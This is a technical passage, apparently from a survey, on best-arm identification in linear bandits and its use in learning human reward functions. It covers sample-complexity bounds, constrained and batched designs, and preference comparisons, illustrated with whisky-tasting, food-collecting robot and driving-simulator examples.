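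Suppose the angle is 0.1 radians and the guest's θ equals the features of one bottle. That bottle is worth 1, its twin is worth 0.995, and the other 98 bottles are worth nothing to this guest. Separating the twins takes many queries because the gap is only 0.005. If all the queries go to the right pair, the quantity that multiplies log(1/δ) in the lower bound, before its factor of 2, is 4/0.005², or 160,000. A static plan has to work whichever pair matters, so it spreads its queries over all fifty pairs, which raises that quantity to 8 million. An adaptive learner finds the right distillery after comparatively few queries, because the other bottles are worth so much less. It then uses almost all its queries on the twins, and so needs about a fiftieth as many as the static plan.

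The saving depends on the guest's tastes as well as on the bottles. If the guest liked all fifty distilleries about equally, the adaptive learner would also have to separate the twins in many pairs, and most of its advantage would disappear.

### What adapting saves in the worst case

Maiti and colleagues asked how much of the advantage survives when θ is as unfavourable as possible. In their setting the learner can query any option and has to name an epsilon-best one. They found the exact order of growth for static designs, which is

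d·log(1/δ)/ε² + w²/ε²

The first part is the number of samples needed to reach the required confidence. Every procedure, adaptive or not, provably needs that many for some θ, so adapting can only reduce the second part.

The number w is the Gaussian width of the set of options. Suppose every option is worth exactly zero. After N queries, noise will still make some option look better than zero. Under the design that minimizes this error, the highest estimate is w/√N on average, so reducing the error to about ε takes w²/ε² queries. With 100 unrelated options, each estimate has a standard error of 10/√N, and the highest is typically 2.5 standard errors too high. This makes w about 25 and w² about 630, which is on the order of d·log d. If the options fill a ball in 100 dimensions, some option always lies in the direction of the noise, so w is about 100 and w² about 10,000.

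The static procedure that reaches this bound takes half of its queries from the G-optimal design, which keeps the error of each estimate small, and half from the design that minimises the width. The learner then computes a least-squares estimate and names the option with the highest estimated value.

Maiti and colleagues compared the width part with what an adaptive procedure needs for several standard sets of options. The table uses 100 features, omits constant factors, and gives the numbers in units of 1/ε².

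| Options | Static design | Least that any adaptive procedure needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated options | 460 | 100 |
| All points of a unit ball, or all corners of a cube | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Every choice of 4 items out of 100 | 1,290 | 400 |
| Ten separate problems with ten options each, where a query picks one option in every problem and returns the sum | 2,300 | 1,000 |

The savings in the first, third and fourth rows are at most logarithmic factors. Median Elimination achieves the saving for unrelated options. Maiti and colleagues extended it to any finite set of options by dividing the set into d regions, finding a good candidate in each, and running Median Elimination on the candidates. A chance overestimate then does harm mainly in the region containing the best option.

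A rough calculation shows why adapting saves nothing on the cube. Each option sets every feature to +1 or −1, so the best option matches the signs of the weights in θ. In the hard case, each of the 100 weights has size about ε/100. Getting most of the signs right requires a standard error of about ε/100 on each weight, which takes about 10,000/ε² queries. Every query already measures all the weights at once and equally well, so the learner can't use the answers to choose a more informative query.

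### A hundred balls

Maiti and colleagues also built a set of options where adapting saves far more than a logarithmic factor, which they describe as the first such example. The set consists of k balls, each with its own d features, where k is between d and d². In the whisky version, k distilleries each have d casks and can blend them in any proportions, subject to a limit on the total. Knowing the guest's taste for one distillery's casks doesn't help predict their taste for another's.

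A static design must make enough queries to find the best blend at every distillery. Each distillery takes on the order of d²/ε² queries, so k distilleries take k·d²/ε². An adaptive learner first estimates how good the best blend at each distillery could be, which takes only about d/ε² queries per distillery, and then searches for that blend only at the most promising one. The total is about (k·d + d²)/ε².

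With d = k = 100, this is 1,000,000/ε² for the static design and 20,000/ε² for the adaptive one, a fifty-fold saving. The theorem gives a smaller saving. All hundred estimates have to be right at the same time, which multiplies k·d by log k, or 4.6, and raises the adaptive total to about 56,000/ε². Setting δ to 5 per cent adds another 30,000/ε² to both designs. The ratio is then about 12, ignoring constants, which could move it in either direction.

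This saving holds for the worst possible θ, unlike the one on the paired whiskies. But it comes entirely from the part of the query count that doesn't depend on δ. If δ were as small as e⁻¹⁰⁰, the part that does depend on δ would be as large as the rest of the static learner's query count, and most of the saving would disappear.

### Learning how good the best option is without finding it

The construction works because learning the value of the best option in a ball takes far fewer queries than learning which option is best. In a unit ball, the best option points in the same direction as θ, and its value is the length of θ, written r. Finding the direction requires all d weights, whereas the length is a single number.

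Maiti and colleagues first get a rough estimate of r that is right to within a factor of two, and then

1. draw a random direction in which every feature is +1/√d or −1/√d;
2. query that direction about d/r² times and average the answers;
3. square the average, subtract the part of the square that noise alone would produce, and multiply by d;
4. repeat this for about (r²/ε²)·log(1/δ) random directions, average the results and take the square root.

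A random direction has a value of about r/√d, which is much smaller than the noise in one answer. Step 2 repeats the query just often enough to make the noise about as small as the value. Squaring keeps positive and negative values from cancelling out, and step 3 gives r² on average. The r² in step 4 cancels the one in step 2, so the total is on the order of (d/ε²)·log(1/δ) whatever the length of θ. For 100 features, a length of 1 and an ε of 0.1, this is roughly 10,000 queries (100 directions with 100 queries each), multiplied by log(1/δ). Finding a nearly best option in the same ball would take roughly a million queries.

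Maiti and colleagues don't know whether the best value can always be estimated with so few samples, or which property of a set of options determines whether adapting saves a logarithmic factor or much more.

### Costs that don't depend on the error probability

The number of queries that an algorithm needs usually has the form H₁·log(1/δ) + H₂. The characteristic time T* gives H₁ exactly, and much of the theory covers the limit in which δ is so small that H₂ doesn't matter. At a δ of 5 per cent, log(1/δ) is only about 3, so for the ball in 100 dimensions H₁·log(1/δ) is about 300/ε², while H₂ is about 10,000/ε².

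The proven values of H₂ for algorithms that reach T* in the limit can be enormous. *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists several, including a term of order n·T*² for one game-based method, where n is the number of options. For the example with 100 options and a T* of 1,600, that is 256 million queries, against a lower bound of 4,240. The method would surely stop much sooner in practice, but nobody can predict from such a guarantee how many queries a real problem will take.

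Katz-Samuels and colleagues reduced H₂ for options with features by choosing queries that minimise a Gaussian width. The width treats a thousand near-copies of one whisky as roughly one chance to be misled, whereas the logarithm in RAGE's guarantee treats them as a thousand separate chances.

The factor of log(1/Δ_min) in RAGE's guarantee, which is 9.2 for a smallest gap of 0.0001, may be unnecessary, as Fiez and colleagues suspect, but some extra dependence on the gap has to remain. Jin and colleagues cite a result that with only two options, a learner who doesn't know the gap Δ needs on the order of log log(1/Δ)/Δ² queries as the gap shrinks. The learner has to test for a gap of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which takes about log(1/Δ) tests, and each test could give a false alarm. Protecting against that many possible false alarms adds a factor of about the logarithm of the number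 of tests, which is only about 2.2 for a gap of 0.0001.

### The gap-entropy conjecture

Two papers from September 2026 settled most of what was unknown about H₂ for unrelated options. They proved Chen and Li's 2016 conjecture for Gaussian answers with standard deviation 1, means between 0 and 1, and a single best option.

The conjecture groups the rivals by the size of their gaps, so that gaps between a half and one go into one group, gaps between a quarter and a half into the next, and so on. Let H be the sum of 1/Δ² over all the rivals, and let p_r be the fraction of H that comes from group r. The gap entropy is

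Ent = Σ p_r · log(1/p_r)

*A Positive Resolution of the Gap-Entropy Conjecture* (Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto, 2026) proved that the smallest possible expected number of queries, averaged over all orderings of the options, is H·(log(1/δ) + Ent), up to constant factors. Averaging over orderings rules out procedures that just guess the right label.

The entropy term comes from dividing the total error allowance δ among the groups. Ruling out group r with an error of at most δ·p_r takes about p_r·H·log(1/(δ·p_r)) queries, and summing over the groups gives H·(log(1/δ) + Ent). The learner doesn't know H or the fractions p_r, so *Towards Instance Optimal Bounds for Best Arm Identification* (2016) used elimination with a guessed value of H.

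The entropy is usually small. In the example with one rival 0.1 behind and 98 rivals 0.5 behind, the close rival contributes 100 to H and the others contribute 392. These fractions of 0.20 and 0.80 give an entropy of 0.5, compared with a log(1/δ) of 3 at a δ of 5 per cent. The entropy is zero if all the rivals have similar gaps. If ten groups contributed equally, it would be log 10, or 2.3, and the total would nearly double.

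Both papers also give a single algorithm that comes within a constant factor of this bound, apart from an extra term of log log(1/Δ)/Δ² queries for the closest rival. *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* removed a further logarithmic factor that earlier algorithms had on this term, along with the restrictions on the gaps that earlier lower bounds required. The constants remain unspecified, so the theorem shows how the number of queries grows but not whether a given problem takes 2,000 or 20,000.

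### With a fixed budget, no single number measures difficulty

In the fixed-confidence setting, when δ is small, no delta-correct procedure can beat T*, and Track-and-Stop reaches it on every problem. In the fixed-budget setting, a good procedure's probability of error falls exponentially as the budget grows. Qin (2022), in *Open Problem*, asked whether this setting has a number similar to T*, meaning a fastest possible rate that one procedure can achieve on every problem.

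The natural benchmark is the static oracle, which knows the true values and fixes the best share of queries for each option in advance. In *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, Degenne (2023) proved that if a fixed-budget complexity exists, the static oracle determines it. He also proved that none exists for two options with yes-or-no answers. One does exist for two options with Gaussian answers and known noise, and the best procedure there is non-adaptive, querying each option in proportion to its standard deviation.

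Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, then answered Qin's question for three or more options. For Gaussian, yes-or-no and many other kinds of answers, every procedure does worse than the static oracle on some problem. With three options, every procedure has some problem on which its error rate falls at no more than 85 per cent of the oracle's speed. With 100 options, the limit is 29 per cent, so reaching the same very small error on such a problem takes at least about three and a half times the oracle's budget.

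The proof considers a case where the marks so far put bottle A slightly ahead of B and far ahead of C. Bad luck could have produced these marks even if B is better than A, or if C is the best bottle and has had a run of terrible marks. Guarding against the first error takes sips of A and B, while guarding against the second takes sips of C. The oracle knows which error to guard against, but the host doesn't and has to divide a limited number of sips between them. In the fixed-confidence setting, the host could keep pouring until reaching the required confidence.

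Goldberger's penalty grows only like the logarithm of the number of options, so it doesn't conflict with the result that a fixed budget is no harder than fixed confidence up to logarithmic factors. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* proves this result by turning any good fixed-confidence procedure into a fixed-budget one. The method splits the budget into equal stages and runs the procedure from scratch in each, starting with a very strict δ and relaxing it each time. The answer comes from the first stage in which the procedure stops on its own. With five bottles and forty sips, this gives three stages of 13 sips, with a δ of 1/16, then 1/4, then 1/2. Forty sips are too few for the theorem to give any guarantee, but the method works the same way with larger budgets.

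Qin also asked whether any procedure is never worse than equal sampling. Imbens, Qin and Wager (2025), in *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials*, found that with at least three options, simple elimination in batches is strictly better on every problem, measured by how fast the error falls in large samples. Goldberger reports that with two options and yes-or-no outcomes, no procedure is better than equal sampling on every problem.

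Other researchers aim for the best worst-case guarantee. An earlier method by Komiyama and colleagues achieved the optimal worst-case rate but needed too much computation to be practical. Their newer method, Almost Tracking, from *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification*, uses a simple formula and comes within a constant factor of the optimum. It doesn't need to know the budget in advance, which suits a host whose guest may leave at any moment. It also outperformed existing methods on synthetic and real data.

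### How many rounds of adaptation are enough?

A learner often can't change its plan after every answer. A questionnaire brings in many answers at once, and a clinical trial may take months to produce any. The learner then works in batches, choosing all the queries in a batch before seeing any of that batch's answers. RAGE works this way, and it needed about twelve batches on the test problem of Soare and colleagues.

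When δ is extremely small, very few batches are enough. Jin and colleagues gave an algorithm that reaches T* in the limit with three batches on average. A rough first batch uses a tiny fraction of the total samples and lets the learner estimate the ideal shares.

At ordinary values of δ the learner needs more batches because it doesn't know how hard the problem is. A large first batch wastes queries if the problem is easy, and a small one reveals too little if it is hard. Tuynman and Degenne (2025), in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration*, studied procedures that stay within a constant factor of T*·log(1/δ) queries on every problem whose characteristic time T* is at least T_min. They showed that such a procedure needs on the order of log(T*/T_min) batches, divided by a term that grows much more slowly. Their proof uses a chain of problems in which all the gaps shrink by the same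 factor at each link. Neighbouring problems are so alike that one batch sized for the easier one can't reliably reveal the harder one.

Their algorithm almost matches this. It starts with a guess T₀ for the characteristic time and doubles the guess in each phase, querying all options equally often. Once the estimates show that T* lies below the current guess, it spends one more batch in nearly ideal shares and tests whether it can stop. The number of batches is about log₂(T*/T₀) plus a constant. In the example with a T* of 1,600, a first guess of 100 leads to four doublings and a first guess of 1 to about eleven. If the learner knows T* beforehand, a fixed number of batches is enough. Tuynman and Degenne put this number at five, although the bound in their theorem works out to eight.

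The tests used a δ of 5 per cent and problems with ten options, where the best was worth 1 and the rest between 0.6 and 0.9. Over 1,000 runs the algorithm used about as few batches as one by Jin and colleagues designed for finite δ. It also needed fewer queries, apparently because the other algorithm's batches were too large for this error level. The tested algorithm's weakness is the equal sampling in its early phases, for which the proven bound with n options is on the order of n·T*·log T* queries. Elimination in batches avoids the factor n by dropping poor options early.

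## When is learning a person's reward function a problem of this kind?

The results so far assume that the options are already listed and described by features, and that we know what each query measures. A system learning what a person wants doesn't start with such a list. It has to adopt a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, while the person can usually rate only a single outcome or a short stretch of behaviour. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) showed in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* that, under certain assumptions, the problem is a transductive linear bandit with policies as the options and questions to the person as the queries.

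### Turning policies into options

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program moves through states and collects a reward in each. Usually a designer writes down the reward of every state. Here only the person knows the rewards, so the program has to ask about them, but it can work out what each policy would do without asking.

Let r(s) be the reward of state s, and let f(s) be the number of visits to s that a policy makes on average. (Many applications give later visits less weight.) The policy's expected total reward, known as its return, is

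return = f(1)·r(1) + f(2)·r(2) + f(3)·r(3) + …

This is the linear model from before, with the visit counts as the option's features and the list of rewards as the reward vector θ. The return is always linear in the visit counts, though it may depend on the policy's individual actions in a complicated way.

A question fits the model if its answer, apart from noise, is a weighted sum of rewards. The weights are the question's features. Rating one state puts a weight of 1 on that state. Rating a stretch of behaviour puts a weight of 1 on each state in it. Asking how much better one state is than another puts 1 on the first and −1 on the second.

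The proposition covers any problem with finitely many states and actions, a fixed list of candidate policies and a list of such questions. Finding the policy with the highest return is then a transductive linear bandit, where Z contains the policies' visit counts and X contains the questions' weights. The proof only matches up the definitions, but the proposition implies that the lower bound and the algorithms for transductive bandits also apply to questions put to a person.

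Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already made the same conversion for a system that learns from a person's demonstrations. They also covered rewards that depend on a few features of each state. An option's features are then the average totals of those state features, so the problem's size depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

### Apple or corn

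Lindner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can take only four steps through a small grid with walls, and more food is always better. It can ask the person to rate an apple, some corn, a cherry and a pear. Only two policies could be best. Both collect the cherry and skip the pear, but one also collects the apple and the other the corn.

Suppose the person's ratings would average 6 for the apple, 5 for the corn, 8 for the cherry and 3 for the pear, with a standard deviation of 1. Listing the foods in that order gives

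- apple policy: (1, 0, 1, 0), worth 14
- corn policy: (0, 1, 1, 0), worth 13
- difference direction y: (1, −1, 0, 0), a gap of 1

The difference direction no longer includes the cherry or the pear. When each question rates one food, v(y) is y₁²/w₁ + y₂²/w₂ + …, as before. The last column of the table gives the lower bound at δ = 5 per cent, which is 2 × 2.65 × v(y) for a gap of 1.

| What the robot asks | v(y) | Questions needed |
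|---|---|---|
| Ratings of all four foods, a quarter of the questions each | 1/¼ + 1/¼ = 8 | 42 |
| Ratings of the apple and the corn, half each | 1/½ + 1/½ = 4 | 21 |
| How much better the apple is than the corn | 1 | 5 |

Leaving out the cherry and the pear cuts the number of questions in half, because half of the ratings in the first plan do not affect the choice.

The direct comparison saves another factor of four. If the robot splits N ratings evenly between apple and corn, each average has a variance of 2/N, and the difference between the averages has a variance of 4/N. If the robot instead asks N times how much better the apple is, every answer measures the difference, and the average has a variance of 1/N. One factor of two comes from asking about both foods in each question, and the other from having one noisy average in the result instead of two. Without noise, the three plans would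 need four, two and one questions, so the comparison would save only a factor of two.

The factor of four also requires a comparison to be as precise as a single rating. If the person compares two foods by silently rating each and subtracting, the noise variance doubles (v(y) = 2) and the saving falls to a factor of two.

### Which reward distinctions matter

The example suggests a general definition of which reward changes matter. A change in the reward vector from θ to θ + u can affect the choice only if y·u is nonzero for at least one difference direction y between policies that could still be the best. Otherwise, every comparison between those policies comes out the same, so the robot doesn't need to know about the change.

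The robot's choice stays the same if the cherry's value rises, the pear's value falls, or the apple's and corn's values rise by the same amount. The reward vector has four numbers, but only the difference between the apple's value and the corn's affects the choice. Separate ratings of the apple and the corn are therefore still partly wasteful, since they also measure how good the two foods are on average.

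The overall scale of the rewards doesn't affect which policy is best either. Doubling every reward doubles the difference between any two policies but doesn't change which one is better. The scale does affect how many questions the robot needs, because larger differences are easier to detect at the same noise level.

What the robot needs to learn depends on which policies are still plausible. The robot could ignore the cherry only because it knew that more food is always better. If the person might dislike cherries, policies that avoid the cherry would also be plausible, and the robot would have to ask about it. But it would only need to learn whether the cherry's value is above zero, and with a true average of 8, one rating would almost settle that.

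The environment also affects which items the robot should ask about. Suppose the floor near the apple is slippery, so that the apple policy ends up at the pear one time in ten. The difference direction is then (0.9, −1, 0, 0.1). The ideal shares of the ratings are proportional to the absolute values of its entries, which gives 45 per cent to the apple, 50 to the corn, 5 to the pear and none to the cherry.

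Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, found a similar pattern when they searched for the states whose rewards are most worth labelling in a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The most useful labels were those that guide a policy along the best route and those that help it recover after straying. When the labels were well chosen, their learner found near-optimal policies with far fewer of them than full labelling requires. However, the learner treats every missing reward as zero or as the lowest possible reward, so some labels may be useful mainly because they correct that guess.

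More differences between reward functions matter when the learned reward has to guide more choices. Amin and colleagues proved that adding the same constant to every state is the only change to a reward function that preserves the best policies in every possible environment, even after a known, task-specific reward is added. Scale matters in this setting because the system has to weigh the person's rewards against the task's.

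In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) let the designer choose when two reward functions count as the same, for example when they rank a given set of behaviours in the same way. Their method then picks the questions expected to bring the remaining plausible reward functions closest together by that standard. They argue that the usual method, which picks the questions that reveal the most about all the reward weights, treats a weight that affects few behaviours as just as important as one that affects nearly all of them.

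Ranking every behaviour is a stricter standard than finding the best one. If the robot also had to say whether a pear is better than an apple, it would have to ask about the pear even when the floor was dry.

### What the proposition assumes

The reduction depends on several assumptions, and each of them excludes some realistic cases.

| Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| There are finitely many states and actions. | A car whose position and speed vary continuously |
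| A policy's value is the sum of the rewards of the states it visits. | A second dessert that is worth less than the first |
| The system knows how often each policy visits each state. | Settings where trying a policy is expensive and no good simulator exists |
| The list of candidate policies is fixed. | Finding a policy better than any on the list |
| Answers are weighted sums of rewards plus noise that averages out. | A person who consistently overrates whatever looks familiar |
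| The questions cover every difference direction that matters. | Policies that differ in something the system cannot ask about |
| Only the final choice counts, in one environment. | Reusing the answers for a different task |

Some of these conditions are easy to relax. The first is unnecessary if the reward depends on a few known features, because the average feature totals replace the visit counts. The second often holds if the state includes more history, such as whether the person has already had dessert, but this can greatly increase the number of unknown rewards.

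The coverage assumption can fail if the person will say how much better one food is than another but won't rate a food on its own. Such answers can settle the choice between the apple and the corn, because both policies collect two items, but not the choice between a policy that collects the apple and the corn and one that collects only the cherry. Adding the same positive amount to every food's value would raise the first policy's total by more, but it wouldn't change any comparison between single foods.

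As in the whisky example, asking more questions doesn't correct a systematic error, such as a person overrating corn by two marks. The restriction to one environment is less strict. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a learned reward carries over to new environments, with some error from the reward directions that the learning didn't cover.

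### When the system doesn't know how its environment behaves

The third assumption matters more than it might seem. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) examines whether learning only the differences between policies is still enough when a system must also learn how its environment behaves.

They constructed an example with two policies that behave identically except in two rare states. These states have a combined probability of at most 3ε, where ε is the loss the learner will accept. The first policy acts well in one rare state and badly in the other, and the second does the reverse. Which policy is better therefore depends on the rewards in these states and how often each state comes up. The person can supply the rewards, but the learner needs experience of the environment to find out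 how often the states come up.

The bound based on difference directions does not reflect this difficulty. In the example, it is at most 15·log(1/(2.4δ)) trial runs, however small ε is. Narang and colleagues proved that any procedure needs at least (1/ε)·log(1/(2.4δ)) runs. With an ε of 0.001 and a δ of 5 per cent, these bounds are about 32 and 2,100 runs, respectively.

The remedy is to learn how one reference policy behaves and then how each of the others deviates from it, instead of estimating every policy separately. The problem disappears when the system's actions don't affect which situations come next. Learning only the differences is then enough, even if the system doesn't know how often each situation arises. Lindner and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the system can easily interact with its environment, so that only its questions to the person need to be limited.

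### More policies than anyone can list

Even a small problem can have far too many policies to list. One of Lindner and colleagues' test environments is a 10 by 10 grid with five possible actions in each square. Choosing one action for every square gives 5¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁷⁰. RAGE, the elimination method for transductive problems, would have to consider every pair of them.

Lindner and colleagues replace the full list with a handful of sampled candidates:

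1. Draw a complete reward function at random from the posterior distribution.
2. Find the best policy for this reward function with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.
3. Repeat until there are enough candidates, which was five in most of their experiments.

A policy can become a candidate only if it is the best under some reward function consistent with the answers. As answers accumulate, the sampled reward functions become more alike, and so do the candidates. Lindner and colleagues find the pair of candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain, then ask the question that most reduces this uncertainty. They show that this approximates the allocation RAGE computes for all pairs at once. But RAGE's guarantee doesn't apply here, because a small sample may leave out the best policy.

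Their tests with two simulated robots show how much the candidates matter. Each robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a simulated expert rated clips of movement. The table shows how much lower the final policy's return was after 20 questions than the return of a policy trained on the true reward.

| How the method chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
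| Sampled candidates, updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Sampled candidates, updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| Sampled candidates, updated twice | 5.1 | 8 |
| Sampled candidates, updated once at the start | 7.6 | 12 |
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| To learn as much as possible about the whole reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |

Even candidates drawn before the first answer were better than none, but most of the benefit came from updating them. The updates are slow because each one requires training several new policies. With frequent updates, a run took about 40 hours, compared with two or three hours for the methods without candidates. The longer run is worthwhile only if the person's time is much more valuable than the computer's.

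In three small test environments, the method found better policies with fewer questions than its competitors, even though its estimates of the person's rewards were usually less accurate when averaged over all states. This is to be expected, because the method ignores rewards that don't affect the choice of policy.

In a driving simulator with few reward weights, the method was only slightly better than one that tried to learn all the weights. On eight standard simulated-robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few. All the answers in these experiments came from a program that knew the true reward, so they don't show how well the method works with people whose answers break its assumptions.

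Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also avoid listing the policies, and they do prove guarantees. Their algorithm explores with randomly perturbed reward estimates, collects a batch of behaviour pairs, and uses optimal design to choose which pairs to ask about. Instead of a list of policies, it needs a reinforcement-learning routine that can find a good policy for a given reward. Because the questions come in batches, several people can answer them at the same time.

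### When the goal is known and the limits are not

Sometimes the system knows what to maximise and only has to ask what is acceptable. In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) give the example of a manufacturer who wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95 per cent of customers like. The manufacturer can calculate the calories from the recipe, but needs a trial to find out whether customers like the cookie.

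In constrained linear best-arm identification, each option x has a reward θ·x and a constraint value φ·x, and the learner knows the weight vector θ but not φ. Querying an option returns its constraint value plus noise. The learner has to find the option with the highest reward among those whose constraint value is within a limit. It may query options that break the limit, as long as its final choice doesn't.

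The whisky host faces this problem when looking for the cheapest bottle that the guest would rate at least 6 on average. The table uses the five average marks from before, with invented prices.

| Price | Guest's average mark | Distance from 6 | Ideal share of sips |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | 3 | 3 | 7% |
| £30 | 5 | 1 | 64% |
| £50 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 29% |
| £70 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| £90 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

The right answer is the £50 bottle. To be sure of it, the host has to know that the guest would accept this bottle and would reject the two cheaper ones. It doesn't matter what the guest thinks of the two more expensive bottles.

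The lower bound follows this reasoning. An opponent can change the right answer either by making the best permitted option unacceptable or by making an option with a higher reward acceptable. Let c(x) be the distance between an option's constraint value and the limit. With noise of standard deviation 1, the bound is

expected number of queries ≥ 2H · kl(δ, 1 − δ)

H = min over w, max over x, of v(x)/c(x)²

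where the maximum runs over the best permitted option and every option with at least as high a reward. (Lindner and colleagues use log(1/(2.4δ)), which is slightly smaller than kl(δ, 1 − δ).) In the unconstrained problem, the formula has the difference between two options on top and the gap underneath. Here it has a single option on top and its distance from the limit underneath, because the learner compares each option with the limit and not with its rivals.

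For unrelated options, H is the sum of 1/c(x)² over the options that matter. For the whiskies this is 1/9 + 1 + 1/2.25 = 1.56, so at a δ of 5 per cent the bound is about 8 sips. Finding the guest's favourite among the same five bottles takes at least 86 sips. The favourite is also the £50 bottle, but to know that, the host has to separate its average of 7.5 from another bottle's 7. Showing that it is good enough only requires separating 7.5 from the threshold of 6, which is known exactly.

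The constrained problem isn't always easier. If the £30 bottle averaged 5.9, the host would need more than 500 sips to reject it. In the worst case, H is d/C², where d is the number of features and C is the distance between the limit and the option closest to it.

### Asking only about options that could still be the answer

Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), has the same structure as RAGE. It starts with every option on an uncertain list. In each round, the learner

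1. computes the G-optimal design for the uncertain options;
2. asks enough queries in those shares to halve the margins of error;
3. estimates the constraint values from this round's answers alone, with a margin of error for each option;
4. takes an option off the uncertain list if it is clearly within the limit, clearly beyond it, or worse in reward than some option that is clearly within it.

The learner stops when the list is empty and returns the option with the highest reward among those clearly within the limit.

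Suppose the host's estimates happen to equal the true averages, and the margin is 1.4 marks after the first round. The £50 bottle lies between 6.1 and 8.9, so it is acceptable. The £20 and £70 bottles are clearly below 6. The £90 bottle lies between 5.6 and 8.4, so it may or may not be acceptable, but the host can drop it because it costs more than the £50 bottle. Only the £30 bottle remains undecided, with a range of 3.6 to 6.4. The host pours only that bottle in the second round, and the margin shrinks to 0.7, which puts it below 6 as well.

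Lindner and colleagues proved that ACOL is delta-correct and matches the worst-case bound up to logarithmic factors. It can need more queries than the lower bound for a particular problem, because the learner doesn't know in advance which option is the answer. For example, the host has to pour the £70 and £90 bottles too in the first round.

They also tested a greedy version, which drops the rounds and always queries the uncertain option whose constraint value is known least precisely. Updating after every answer requires wider margins, as it does in the problem without constraints, and the greedy version with proven margins needed more queries than ACOL.

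### Tests on synthetic problems

Lindner and colleagues' first synthetic problem has many features that are irrelevant to the answer. Two options point in the same direction, one just within the limit and the other just beyond it. Each remaining option depends on a different feature, is clearly within the limit and has a reward of zero. Spreading queries equally over all d features takes d times as many as concentrating them on the one that matters. As the researchers added irrelevant features, uniform sampling and a fixed G-optimal design needed more and more queries. The number stayed the same for ACOL and for an oracle that knew the constraint.

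In the second problem, the options were random points on a sphere, and the constraint weights were the difference between the two closest points. ACOL again needed fewer queries than the other methods with guarantees. In rare cases it needed fewer than the oracle. Lindner and colleagues attribute this mostly to small differences in the lengths of the rounds.

Narrowing the margins had a larger effect than choosing better queries. When Lindner and colleagues set the margins by hand instead of using the proven formula, the methods needed several orders of magnitude fewer queries and still always found the right option. The greedy version was usually best or close to it, but on the sphere problem a simpler rule, which queried the uncertain option with the highest reward, did better.

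They also tried a rule that queries only options already known to be within the limit, as a learner must when exceeding it does harm even during testing. This rule needed far more queries than the greedy version on a simple problem with ten options in a line, and it got stuck on the other problems. Forbidden options can be highly informative, as the poor option e₂ was in the test problem of Soare and colleagues. Asking a person to judge a simulated recording of a dangerous manoeuvre is therefore useful as well as harmless.

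### Learning what counts as acceptable driving

The last test used a driving simulator with a car on a three-lane road with other traffic. The options were driving controllers computed in advance. The known reward was for driving at a target speed, and the unknown constraint combined six rules, such as staying on the road, keeping within the speed limit and not getting too close to other cars. Each query tested one controller and returned a simulated yes-or-no verdict, with probabilities linear in the constraint value.

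ACOL needed about 100,000 queries, fewer than any other method with a guarantee. With margins set by hand, the number fell to about 1,000, which is still a lot of verdicts to ask of one person. The methods still chose the right controller every time as long as the margins weren't too narrow, but nothing guarantees this on a new problem, where nobody knows how narrow the margins can safely be.

Lindner and colleagues also compared limiting the constraint value with penalizing it, which means subtracting λ times that value from the reward. They tested both in three scenarios: the original, one where the car had to pull over to the right, and one where other vehicles blocked the road. The car behaved well in all three with the same limit, but the penalty needed a different λ in each. Even the smallest λ that kept the car within the limit gave a lower reward than the limit did.

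Tuning the penalty weight λ may not lead to the best permitted controller. Suppose controller A has a reward of 10 and a constraint value of 2, B has 5 and 0.9, and C has 4 and 0. If the limit on the constraint value is 1, B is the best permitted controller. Subtracting λ times the constraint value from each reward gives scores of 10 − 2λ, 5 − 0.9λ and 4. B beats A only if λ is above about 4.5, and it beats C only if λ is below about 1.1, so no value of λ selects B.

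The guarantee covers only one constraint. In the driving test, the six rules add up to a single total, so a controller can make up for breaking one rule by following the others more closely. Someone who considers keeping a distance from other cars non-negotiable would need a separate limit for it. Lindner and colleagues expect their approach to extend to several constraints.

Later work drops the assumption that the reward is known. In *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, each query returns noisy measurements of both a reward and a cost, and the set of queries may differ from the set of options. A rival that is both over the cost limit and worse than the best permitted option would be the correct choice only if both the reward weights and the cost weights were different. The evidence from the two measurements therefore adds up, making such a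 rival easier to rule out. The algorithm's error probability falls at the fastest possible exponential rate as the query budget grows.

*Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) studies the fixed-confidence setting, where the difficulty depends on which constraints restrict the best solution. The learner has to infer these from noisy estimates of the constraints while deciding what to query next.

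## What changes when people answer with comparisons instead of scores?

The food-collecting robot could ask how much better the apple is than the corn and get a number back. People often struggle to give such numbers consistently, but they can easily say which of two things they prefer. Researchers call such a comparison a duel, and the problem of learning from duels a dueling bandit. The answer names only the winner, so it carries less information than a number, and how much less depends on how strong the preference is.

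### How much one comparison reveals

The standard model of such answers is the logistic model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If a person values A at m more than B, the probability that they choose A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Here m is the strength of the preference. When options have features, m equals x·θ, where x is the difference between the two feature vectors. A comparison is therefore still a query about θ, but the answer depends on x·θ through a curve that flattens at both ends.

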